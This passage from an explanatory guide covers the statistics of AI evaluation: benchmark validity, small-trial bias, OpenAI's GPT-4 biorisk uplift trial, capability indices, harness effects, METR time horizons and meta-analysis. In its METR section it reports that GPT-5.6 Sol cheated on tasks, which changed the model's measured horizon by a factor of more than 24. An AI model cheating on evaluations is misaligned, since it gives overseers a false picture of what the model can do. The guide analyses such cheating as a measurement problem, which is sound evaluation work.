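V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ is how closely the tasks match the ability the test is meant to measure, V₂ is how closely simulated users match real ones, and V₃ is how well graders agree. If a test loses 30% of its validity at the first stage, 20% at the second and 25% at the third, its overall validity is at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. Caban suggests that nobody should base an important decision on a test below 50% without independent validation.

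The product of the three terms would equal the correlation across the whole chain if each term were the correlation between one stage and the next, and if the errors at different stages were independent.

But the three terms are different kinds of quantity, so their product has no clear meaning. V₁ is one minus a distance between two sets of tasks, V₂ measures agreement between success rates, and V₃ measures agreement between graders. Caban describes the limit as conceptual and says it is not a proved theorem.

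If validity means that the score is close to the true success rate, the limit is also false. If half of a test's tasks are the wrong ones but happen to be exactly as hard for the agent as the right ones, V₁ is 0.5 but the score is still correct. Errors can also cancel within a stage. The grader in the earlier example, with s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, gives the correct total when the true success rate is one in three, because the wrong passes and wrong failures are equal in number.

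The published evidence doesn't provide suitable values for the formula either. For SWE-bench, Caban sets V₁ at 0.59 because better test cases changed 41% of the leaderboard. But small changes in scores can reorder a close ranking, so this doesn't mean that 41% of the tasks were faulty. V₃ is undefined for benchmarks with a fixed scoring rule because there is no second grader to disagree. Caban therefore doesn't calculate a total for any of the paper's five benchmark configurations.

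The individual findings are more useful than the formula. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in one benchmark, so it is worth running a do-nothing agent on any new test. Caban also examined 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement beyond chance. The sample was not random, so the share in the whole field could be higher or lower. For a particular study, it is better to estimate each error separately and work out whether it raises or lowers the result.

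### Small trials exaggerate the effects they find

In a small trial, only a large observed effect can be statistically significant. With 9 people per arm, the standardised difference has to be about 1.0 to reach the usual 5% threshold. If the true effect is 0.5, the trial will find a significant benefit only about one time in six. Each time it does, the estimate will be at least double the true effect.

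Here is how this changes with the size of the trial when the true effect is 0.5:

| People per arm | Smallest significant difference | Chance of a significant result | Average estimate when AI shows a significant benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.0 | 17% | 1.3 |
| 25 | 0.57 | 41% | 0.78 |
| 64 | 0.35 | 80% | 0.57 |
| 200 | 0.20 | over 99% | 0.50 |

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It arises when researchers publish, or readers remember, only the significant results. An average of all the trials, significant or not, would be close to 0.5. (With 9 people per arm, it would be about 5% too high, which a standard adjustment called Hedges' g corrects.) Anthropic's planning trials had 8 to 10 people per group, so they were about as small as those in the first row.

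The winner's curse can also create false trends. Suppose the true effect is 0.5 for both an older and a newer model. A small trial of the older model finds a significant effect of 1.3, and a trial of the newer model with 200 people per arm finds 0.5. Readers might wrongly conclude that the newer model is less helpful, or that web search has improved. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals.

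It recommends planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 and using a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about AI. For an effect of 0.35, a trial needs about 220 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, compared with about 130 at the 5% threshold. A stricter threshold reduces false positives, but if the trial stays small, significant results exaggerate the true effect even more. With 9 people per arm, the smallest significant difference at the 0.5% threshold is about 1.5, which is three times a true effect of 0.5.

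### OpenAI's GPT-4 trial and the dispute over multiple tests

OpenAI published its trial in January 2024 and described it as the largest study of its kind so far. The trial recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, so each of the four arms had 25 people. Everyone answered five written questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. OpenAI measured accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and how difficult people found each question. The trial tested only whether people could find information, and involved no laboratory work.

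On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. It raised average completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI compared five measures at each of five stages for each group, and reported that none of the 25 comparisons per group was statistically significant. It concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

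That result depended on a correction for multiple tests. If AI made no difference, 25 independent tests at the 5% level would have a 72% chance of producing at least one false positive. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 25 tests each comparison would need a p-value below 0.2%. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without the correction. It didn't specify which group this applies to, but it probably isn't the students alone, because with 25 students per arm, a gain of 0.25 would be significant only if their average scores had a standard deviation of at most about half a point.

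Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction. In his view, it is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, whereas this trial tested the obvious hypothesis that an LLM makes people more accurate. He also pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five questions, which would happen by chance only one time in 32. On one question, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with 1 of the 25 without it.

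Marcus is right that the correction was too strict for the main question. It made the trial much less sensitive. With 25 people per arm and a significance threshold of 0.2%, a true effect of half a standard deviation on one question would be detected only about 12% of the time. OpenAI wrote that missing a real risk may be much worse than a false alarm, which is a reason to avoid such a strict threshold.

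But dropping the correction is fair only if OpenAI chose total accuracy as its main outcome in advance, and its report doesn't say that it did. Anyone who picks accuracy after seeing the results can't treat it as a single test, because testing five independent measures in two groups would give a 40% chance of at least one false positive even if AI made no difference.

Marcus's other two arguments are weaker. The one-in-32 figure assumes that the five results are independent, but they aren't, because the same experts answered all five questions, just as the same people attempted all 22 steps in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The result of 4 against 1 could also easily be due to chance. If GPT-4 made no difference, a split at least this favourable to it would occur about one time in six, and Marcus picked this question from several.

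The trial therefore gives some evidence, but not strong evidence, that GPT-4 helped the experts. It doesn't show that the benefit was "at most" mild. If the standard error of the experts' gain was half a point, for example, the 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to 1.9 points, and a gain of 1.9 points is almost a fifth of the scale. Marcus called for a larger trial with one test registered in advance, which would have settled the dispute about the correction.

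OpenAI released its raw data, so a reviewer comparing this trial with others can calculate the gain in total accuracy and its standard error for each group. Neither number depends on how many other tests OpenAI ran, so the reviewer doesn't have to decide who was right about statistical significance.

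## Link capability scores from different tests

Capability evaluations usually report one percentage per model, and the models we want to compare have often been given different tests. We can't subtract or average those percentages, because each one depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as the model's ability.

Suppose model A scores 80% on an easy test and 50% on a hard one, an average of 65%. Model B takes only the hard test and scores 60%. B has the lower average, although it scored higher than A on the only test they both took.

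### Separating ability from difficulty

Psychologists had the same problem with students who sat different exams. Their solution was item response theory, which, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* explains, separates true ability from test difficulty. In its two-parameter form, the chance of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, that chance is 50%.

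If all the questions in a test are equally hard, the same formula gives the expected score on the whole test. With a slope of 1, model A's 50% means that its ability equals the hard test's difficulty, and its 80% means that the easy test is 1.39 units less difficult. Here is what one more unit of ability adds at different starting scores:

| Score now | Score with one more unit of ability | Gain |
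|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 points |
| 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| 80% | 92% | 12 points |
| 95% | 98% | 3 points |

The same improvement adds 23 percentage points on the hard test and 12 on the easy one. Someone who saw only the percentages might think the model had improved nearly twice as much at the hard material.

Very easy and very hard questions also provide little information about ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency*, a chapter of the same textbook, gives the information from one answer as a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the question's slope and P is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is highest when P is 50%. With a slope of 1, a hundred questions at that level measure a model's ability with a standard error of 0.2 units. If P is 99% instead, the standard error is about 1 unit, which is too large to tell most competing models apart.

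### Linking through shared models

To place two tests on one scale, we need something they have in common. This can be a model that took both tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | – |
| Model B | – | 85% |
| Model C | 50% | 80% |

C's scores imply that test 2 is 1.39 units easier than test 1. If we set the difficulty of test 1 at zero, A's ability is 0.41 and B's is 1.73 − 1.39, or about 0.35. The two models are about equally able, despite the 25-point gap between their scores. Shared questions can also link the tests. If both include the same 30 questions, we can compare the models' abilities on those, then use the rest to compare the tests' difficulty.

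The result includes the error in every link, as with the three refrigerator trials linked through a telephone line. With 100 questions per test, the 95% interval for the difference between A and B is about −0.9 to 1.0. More shared models would make the link more precise but would not correct the result if the link's assumptions are wrong.

The first assumption is that both tests measure the same single ability. If test 2 is about images and C is unusually good with images, the test will look too easy and B will look too weak. The second is that the questions are equally hard for every model. Suppose C had seen some of test 2's questions in training and would otherwise have scored 70%. With that score, test 2 is only 0.85 units easier than test 1, and B's ability is 0.89, well ahead of A. The third assumption is that the testers put equal effort into getting the best from each model. If they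 gave C better tools on test 2 than B had, test 2 would again look too easy and B too weak. One distorted score for a shared model can shift the estimated ability of every model that took only one of the tests.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 benchmarks and 179 models in this way. They had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Because many benchmarks lack published results for individual questions, they fitted the curve to each model's average score on a whole benchmark. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

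Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale needs a fixed point. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language puzzles, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks, and Google DeepMind funded the original paper but has no rights over the index. Epoch AI rescaled the values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The same index value corresponds to very different percentages on different tests. For example, GPT-5 mini has an index value of about 142 and scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition but 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems.

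An index value can change when Epoch AI adds new data, even if nobody has retested the model, so reviewers should compare values from the same edition. They should also check whose index each value comes from. The online reference page *Epoch AI* reports that Anthropic runs an internal version with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Few results link those benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

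A single score describes general ability fairly well. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not far below the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category. But Ho and colleagues found consistent exceptions. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A small difference in index scores is therefore poor evidence about which model is better at a particular job.

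A score on the general index is even weaker evidence about a job that the benchmarks leave out. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* notes that the general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, and Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate cyber index. The cyber index is the better choice for assessing the risk of cyberattacks.

People disagree about whether equal steps on the index represent equal gains. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the spacing comes from the statistical model's assumptions, as it does with IQ. Ho and colleagues' paper gives the objection some support. When they replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the model fitted the data equally well,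 so we can't tell from the scores alone which spacing is right.

This matters most for claims that progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. But in simulated data with no acceleration, their method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. METR's time horizon, discussed below, also shows faster progress from 2024, but the essay suggests that both trends could come from a shared flaw in measurement. I would trust the index to rank models that are far apart, but not to show a change in the rate of progress without other evidence.

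### Is the common ability just model size?

Larger models tend to do better on almost every test, so a general ability score could mostly reflect size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) tried to separate ability from size using the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. In Kearns's statistical model, size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores. The model also allows for measurement error.

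The two main alternatives each lack one of these features. Latent factor models, which come from research on human intelligence, allow for measurement error but don't account for the size of the AI model. Observational scaling laws condense the scores into a few components and don't allow for measurement error.

Kearns left out one part of the benchmark at a time and fitted each method to the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted part to predict the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for Kearns's model, 1.473 for observational scaling laws, and 3.561 for predictions from size alone.

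The difference between the first two is not statistically significant (p = 0.637). That test seems to treat the two sets of errors as unrelated, although both methods predicted the same 19 parts. A paired test on the published errors is more suitable and gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still not significant. One part, on sequences of events, accounts for 70% of the total difference. Without it, the averages are 0.89 and 0.99.

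The comparison with latent factor models is also mixed. Kearns's model did better on two measures that reward simplicity, but slightly worse on the measures of absolute fit. Kearns also reports that the model removes a dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variation in the standard latent factor model and seemed to represent size. But a latent factor model that used S-shaped curves and ignored size had no dominant factor either. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variation, compared with 41%, 36% and 14% in Kearns's model. The change from straight lines to curves probably explains most of the dominant factor's disappearance, which is another reason not to treat percentages as a uniform scale.

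The thesis covers only multiple-choice puzzles and open models, so its results may not hold for the agent tests that now matter most. It gives good reason to allow for size and measurement error when linking tests, but does not establish that one method predicts new scores best.

### The same model under two harnesses

A harness is the software around a model in a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and limits. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules players have to discover, and a high score requires finishing in few moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same day.

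With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
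| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels because each is the best score for its harness. At equal effort, the harness changes the score by 36 to 80 points. Cost also varies, so two runs with the same effort setting did not have the same budget.

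The score of 99.9% soon appeared beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW's correction of its own coverage, points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

Sol's score depended heavily on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When two OpenAI staff members kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Neither figure is comparable with the 7.8%, which comes from a different set of games.

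ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness to use when comparing models. ARC Prize argues that one simple harness treats every developer's models alike, while OpenAI recommends the settings its customers use. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its argument is sound for predicting how well a product will work. To compare developers, I would start with the result from the shared harness and report the result from the recommended settings beside it.

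Even a shared harness may suit one model better than another. On the 39 tasks in the corrected version of CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% with the CORE-Agent harness and 94.9% with OpenAI's Codex CLI. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% with CORE-Agent and 92.3% with Anthropic's Claude Code, although its reasoning settings also differed. Claude led by 49 points with the shared harness, but the two models scored about the same when each used its own developer's harness. We can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed "harness effect", because the effect depends on the model.

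Human scores need the same care. ARC Prize says humans can solve all the ARC-AGI-3 games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones. Both can be true because a game counts as solvable even if many people fail it or take too many moves. Anyone who claims that a model has reached "human level" should therefore say whether they mean that it solves all the games or that it matches the average human tester's score.

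### When the questions change

Benchmark designers sometimes find mistakes and release a corrected version under the same name. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that a review of FrontierMath had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). By June, the share with errors had risen to 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives the changes:

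| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Problems in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Suppose a model could solve every sound Tier 4 problem, but version 1 marked it wrong on all 19 faulty ones. It would have scored 62% on version 1 and 100% on version 2 without any change in ability. The real effect was probably smaller, because not every error makes a correct answer impossible. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays posts by Epoch AI, model rankings stayed broadly similar but scores rose. Comparing an old model's version 1 score with a new model's version 2 score would therefore overstate progress.

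The safest remedy is to run the old models on the new version, as Epoch AI has done for some of them. If this isn't possible but results for individual questions are available, a reviewer can recalculate both scores using only the unchanged questions. Partial repairs can introduce a smaller bias. When Epoch AI fixed one Tier 4 problem in January 2026, it retested only the models that had scored over 10% (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*), so weaker models could not gain from the correction.

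### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon avoids an abstract scale by expressing ability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The tasks mostly involve software. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find out how long each task takes skilled people.
2. Run the model on the tasks and record its successes and failures.
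3. Fit an S-shaped curve that relates success to the logarithm of human time, and find the point where it crosses 50%.

The curve is the item response formula again, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Suppose a model's 50% horizon is two hours, and each doubling of task length lowers its log-odds of success by 0.7. It would succeed at 89% of 15-minute tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 30 minutes. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, or that it can do everything a person does in that time.

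METR's human times have the same problems as other expert baselines. If the people METR timed were new to the material, someone familiar with it might take half as long, and halving every human time would halve every horizon. The growth rate would change only if the error differed between short and long tasks, which is a concern because METR has measured human times for few of its longest tasks and estimated the rest.

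Long tasks now matter more for estimating time horizons because recent models complete most of the short ones. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and a model succeeds at 80% of them. Its 50% horizon then lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on the assumed slope. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.7, the horizon is about 63 hours, but if each doubling lowers them by 0.5, it is about 109 hours. METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

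Modelling choices can also change published results. In March 2026, METR made a correction that cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress if horizons double every four months. This is small compared with the differences between model generations, but comparing an old model's uncorrected horizon with a new model's corrected one could make the new model look worse than it is.

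Cheating has had a much larger effect. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly in four runs, failing honestly in three and cheating in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if we discard those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The task is beyond the model's 50% horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

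Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work as intended. Discarding runs with cheating assumes that the model would have done as well on them without cheating as it did on the other runs, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing score. Counting it as failure is the most useful rule for most purposes, although it may understate what the model could do if it didn't cheat. Sol's highest and lowest results under these rules differ by a factor of at least 24, or more than four and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

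METR does not appear to have published a time horizon for any newer model since June 2026, including GPT-6 Astra. Using models available in 2025, Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts ability on the Epoch index to a horizon in minutes, exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58). It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and it converts GPT-5's ability of 2.65 to about three hours. Applying it to Astra would extend it far beyond the models it was fitted to, to horizons so long that METR does not trust its own measurements of them.

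### Comparisons that survive

The safest comparison between two models uses the same questions, harness, budget and scoring rule. The budget includes the number of attempts, the time limit and the computation allowed. Here is how some of the comparisons above measure up:

| Comparison | What differs besides the model | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Astra at 62.7% and Sol at 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 | Possibly the cost of the runs | Compare directly, and state the cost |
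| Astra at 99.9% and Sol at 7.8% | The harness | Do not compare |
| FrontierMath version 1 and version 2 | The questions | Retest the old model, or use only unchanged questions |
| Two values from one edition of the Epoch index | The tests each model took | Compare large gaps in general ability |
| METR horizons from before and after March 2026 | The statistical model | Use recalculated values for both |
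| Sol at 71 hours and another model scored with cheating as failure | The scoring rule | Use Sol's result under the same rule |

When a comparison fails, rerunning the older model is usually better than any statistical adjustment. But developers retire old models, so evaluators should save the model's answer to every question, the full harness settings and the record of each run. This lets others rescore the old results if a question turns out to be faulty or the rule on cheating changes.

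## Pool the studies, or decide not to

Once several effects are on the same scale, a reviewer can average them in a meta-analysis, which gives more weight to more precise studies. The average is useful only if the studies estimate versions of the same effect.

### How the averaging works

Suppose study i reports an effect yᵢ, and vᵢ is the square of its standard error. The usual method, inverse-variance averaging, gives the study a weight of wᵢ = 1 ÷ vᵢ:

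average = Σwᵢyᵢ ÷ Σwᵢ

standard error of the average = 1 ÷ √Σwᵢ

A study with half the standard error of another gets four times the weight in the average. The reviewer converts ratios to logarithms before averaging, so that doubling the odds and halving them count as equally large effects, then converts the average back to a ratio.

These formulas belong to the common-effect model (often called the fixed-effect model), which assumes that every study estimates the same true effect and that the results differ only by chance. In *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, a tutorial for medical researchers, Brini and Leung (2026) consider this assumption reasonable for true replications, such as several hospitals following one protocol, but rarely otherwise.

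The random-effects model assumes that the true effects vary from study to study. Their variance is τ² (tau squared), so τ is the standard deviation of the true effects. To estimate it, we first measure how far the results lie from the common-effect average, relative to their standard errors:

Q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − average)²

With k studies and no real differences, Q would be about k − 1. Two measures use the excess:

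τ² = [Q − (k − 1)] ÷ [Σwᵢ − (Σwᵢ² ÷ Σwᵢ)]

I² = [Q − (k − 1)] ÷ Q

Both are zero if Q is below k − 1. The random-effects model then repeats the averaging with weights of 1 ÷ (vᵢ + τ²). Adding the same τ² to every study's variance makes the weights more equal, so small studies count for more.

I² is the share of the observed variation that comes from real differences between studies. It doesn't measure the size of those differences, though people often read it that way. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1, I² is 80% when each study has a standard error of 0.05, but only 10% when each has a standard error of 0.3. Larger studies therefore raise I² even if the effect of AI varies no more than before.

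The prediction interval is more useful because it gives the range in which the true effect of a new, comparable study should fall:

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and t comes from the t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. In Brini and Leung's example, the 95% confidence interval for a drug's average odds ratio is 1.2 to 1.8, but the prediction interval is 0.7 to 3.1, so the drug helps on average but may do harm in some settings.

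### Pooling three biology trials

We can express results from three of the biology studies described earlier as odds ratios: the main outcome of the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the results of first attempts in the Los Alamos pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues, and the overall result of the digital trial by Zhang and colleagues.

| Study | Odds ratio | Logarithm | Variance | Weight, common-effect | Weight, random-effects |
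|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues (4 of 77 against 5 of 76) | 0.78 | −0.25 | 0.478 | 11% | 34% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues (3 of 5 against 1 of 5) | 6.0 | 1.79 | 2.083 | 2% | 15% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4.16 | 1.43 | 0.060 | 87% | 52% |

For the first two studies, the variance is the sum of the reciprocals of the success and failure counts. In the laboratory trial, that is 1/4 + 1/73 + 1/5 + 1/71, or 0.478. For the digital trial, we can calculate the variance from the published interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The logarithms of the endpoints are 0.96 apart. Dividing by 3.92 gives a standard error of 0.245, and squaring that gives a variance of 0.060.

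Q is 5.4, compared with the 2 we would expect from chance. This gives a τ² of 0.74 and an I² of 63%. The averages are:

| Method | Average odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common-effect | 3.5 | 2.2 to 5.5 |
| Random-effects, standard interval | 2.5 | 0.71 to 8.75 |
| Random-effects, Hartung-Knapp interval | 2.5 | 0.2 to 32 |
| Random-effects, prediction interval | – | 0.000003 to 2 million |

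The digital trial has 87% of the weight in the common-effect result, so that result is weaker evidence that AI helps than it looks. The standard random-effects interval includes 1, so AI may not help at all. That interval is also too narrow, because it treats τ² as known. The Hartung-Knapp method, which Brini and Leung recommend, estimates the standard error from the scatter of the results and uses the t-distribution to allow for the small number of studies. With three studies, it multiplies the standard error by 4.3 instead of 1.96.

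The prediction interval is too wide to use, because the formula's multiplier is 12.7 when there are only three studies. A less cautious version, with k − 1 degrees of freedom, gives 0.02 to 250, which is also too wide. Three studies contain almost no information about how much true effects vary. The 95% interval for τ² runs from 0 to about 46, so an I² of 63% is compatible with real differences between the studies explaining none of the observed variation or almost all of it.

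### What the average of 2.5 refers to

Even a precise average of these studies would be hard to interpret. One odds ratio is for completing three laboratory tasks within eight weeks, another is for completing a three-day task on the first attempt with an expert nearby, and the third is for answering written questions correctly. The average would combine these outcomes in the proportions 34, 15 and 52, which doesn't correspond to anything a person would attempt. The digital trial's odds ratio also seems to be adjusted, while the other two come from raw counts.

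The average depends heavily on which studies happen to have been done. If another team repeated the digital trial and got the same result, the random-effects average would rise from 2.5 to 3.4, even though nothing about AI or laboratory work had changed.

The pooled result also depends on which outcome the reviewer takes from each study. If we replace the main outcome of the laboratory trial with success at cell culture, the average becomes 3.0 and the standard interval runs from 1.5 to 6.0. By that interval, the pooled effect is now statistically significant, although the studies and the people are the same. The Hartung-Knapp interval, 0.8 to 11, still includes 1.

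Brini and Leung point out that researchers often refuse to pool studies because they differ, and that meta-analysis would be impossible if studies had to be perfectly similar. They argue that a review of telehealth could combine studies of diabetes and lung disease if the question is whether telehealth helps people with chronic diseases in general. I agree with the principle, and a health service that has to fund one telehealth programme for both diseases can use the combined average. But a developer deciding whether its model needs stronger safeguards has to know whether the model helps people complete a dangerous project. An average based mostly on answers to written questions doesn't measure that, and three studies are too few to explore the differences statistically.

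### Several results from one study

Reviewers have several ways to handle studies that don't fit the simple formulas, but most of these methods need more studies than uplift research has produced.

The formulas assume that each result comes from different people, but Hong and colleagues report four main tasks for the same 153 participants. Entering each task as a separate study would count each participant four times. If the four results each have variance v and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average is v × (1 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 4, or 0.625v. A reviewer who treated them as independent would calculate 0.25v, making the standard error 37% too small. Trials in which two AI groups share a control group, such as Anthropic's planning trial, have a similar problem, because an unusually weak control group makes both models look better.

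When studies report several results each, a multilevel model accounts for this by splitting τ² into variation between studies and variation between results from the same study. Robust standard errors instead estimate the uncertainty from how much whole studies differ, so the reviewer doesn't need to know the correlations between results. The reliability of both methods depends on the number of studies rather than the number of results, and with fewer than about ten studies, even the versions designed for small samples can be unreliable. For a small review, it is simpler to choose one result per study by a rule written in advance.

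### Explaining why studies differ

Meta-regression tests whether effects vary with some feature of the studies, such as the comparator or the type of outcome. In the three-study example, we could compare digital with laboratory tasks. If we assume no other real differences, the odds ratio for the digital trial is 3.7 times the average for the two laboratory studies, with a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 14. But only Zhang and colleagues' trial is digital, so we would get the same result by comparing the studies on any other feature unique to that trial, such as its use of expert-written questions.

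Brini and Leung cite a rule of thumb that meta-regression needs at least ten studies for each feature it tests. The meta-analysis of human-AI teams by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone included 106 experiments, enough to test several features, but uplift trials are much rarer. Even with more studies, meta-regression would have another weakness, because nobody randomly assigned the features. If studies with weak control groups also tend to use easier tasks, the analysis may attribute the effect of the easier tasks to the weak control groups, or the reverse.

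### Using prior knowledge

Bayesian methods combine the data with a prior, a statement of what values are plausible before seeing the results. This can prevent absurd estimates of τ² when there are few studies. With only three studies, however, the choice of prior can decide the answer. To see why, suppose we fix τ and leave the average free:

| Assumed τ | What it means | Average odds ratio | 95% interval |
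|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Most true odds ratios are within a factor of 1.6 of the average | 3.1 | 1.7 to 5.8 |
| 1 | Most true odds ratios are within a factor of 7 of the average | 2.5 | 0.6 to 10 |

Readers will conclude that AI helps if they believe that results vary little between uplift studies (a small τ), but will remain unsure if they believe that results vary a lot. In medicine, researchers can base a prior for τ on hundreds of earlier meta-analyses. Uplift research has no such collection, so a reviewer should show the results for several priors.

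Bayesian pooling is more convincing within a single trial, where everyone has the same training, tools and control condition. Hong and colleagues fitted their model after seeing their results. It pulls the estimate for each task towards the average across tasks, most strongly where successes were rare. When they tried other models, the pooled estimate stayed broadly similar but the estimates for individual tasks changed, which is a good reason to trust the pooled estimate more than the task-level ones.

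### Tests for missing studies

If researchers don't publish small trials that find no effect, the small trials that remain will show larger effects than the big ones. A funnel plot, which graphs each study's effect against its standard error, then looks lopsided. Egger's test checks whether effects rise or fall with the standard error. Trim-and-fill removes the most extreme small studies until the plot is symmetrical, then puts them back, adds a hypothetical study to mirror each one, and recalculates the average.

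Brini and Leung stress that these methods detect small-study effects but can't show their cause. Small trials may have weaker designs, or they may train participants more carefully, so that AI really does help more. In the three-study example, the smallest trial has the largest odds ratio. This is the pattern we would expect if studies were missing, but a ten-person trial could easily produce it by chance. The tests are of little use with fewer than about ten results, and finding no small-study effects doesn't rule out missing studies.

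### Combining evidence without an average

A reviewer who decides not to pool can still reach a conclusion. The simplest way is to list each study's effect, interval and target quantity in a table, with similar outcomes next to one another. For the three biology studies, the table would support the conclusion that LLMs clearly helped novices answer difficult written questions. It would leave uncertain whether LLMs helped novices complete laboratory work, because the larger trial is compatible with anything from one-fifth to three times the odds of success, and the pilot is compatible with almost any effect.

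The summary should not count how many studies found a significant effect. If AI raises scores by half a standard deviation, about six in ten trials with 25 people per arm will not find a significant effect, and a count would suggest that AI probably doesn't help.

### Are LLMs more persuasive than people?

Research on persuasion has enough studies for a meta-analysis. For *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) searched five databases in May 2025 for experiments that compared LLMs with human persuaders. They found seven studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 effect estimates. The pooled difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of LLMs (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09), and I² was 76%.

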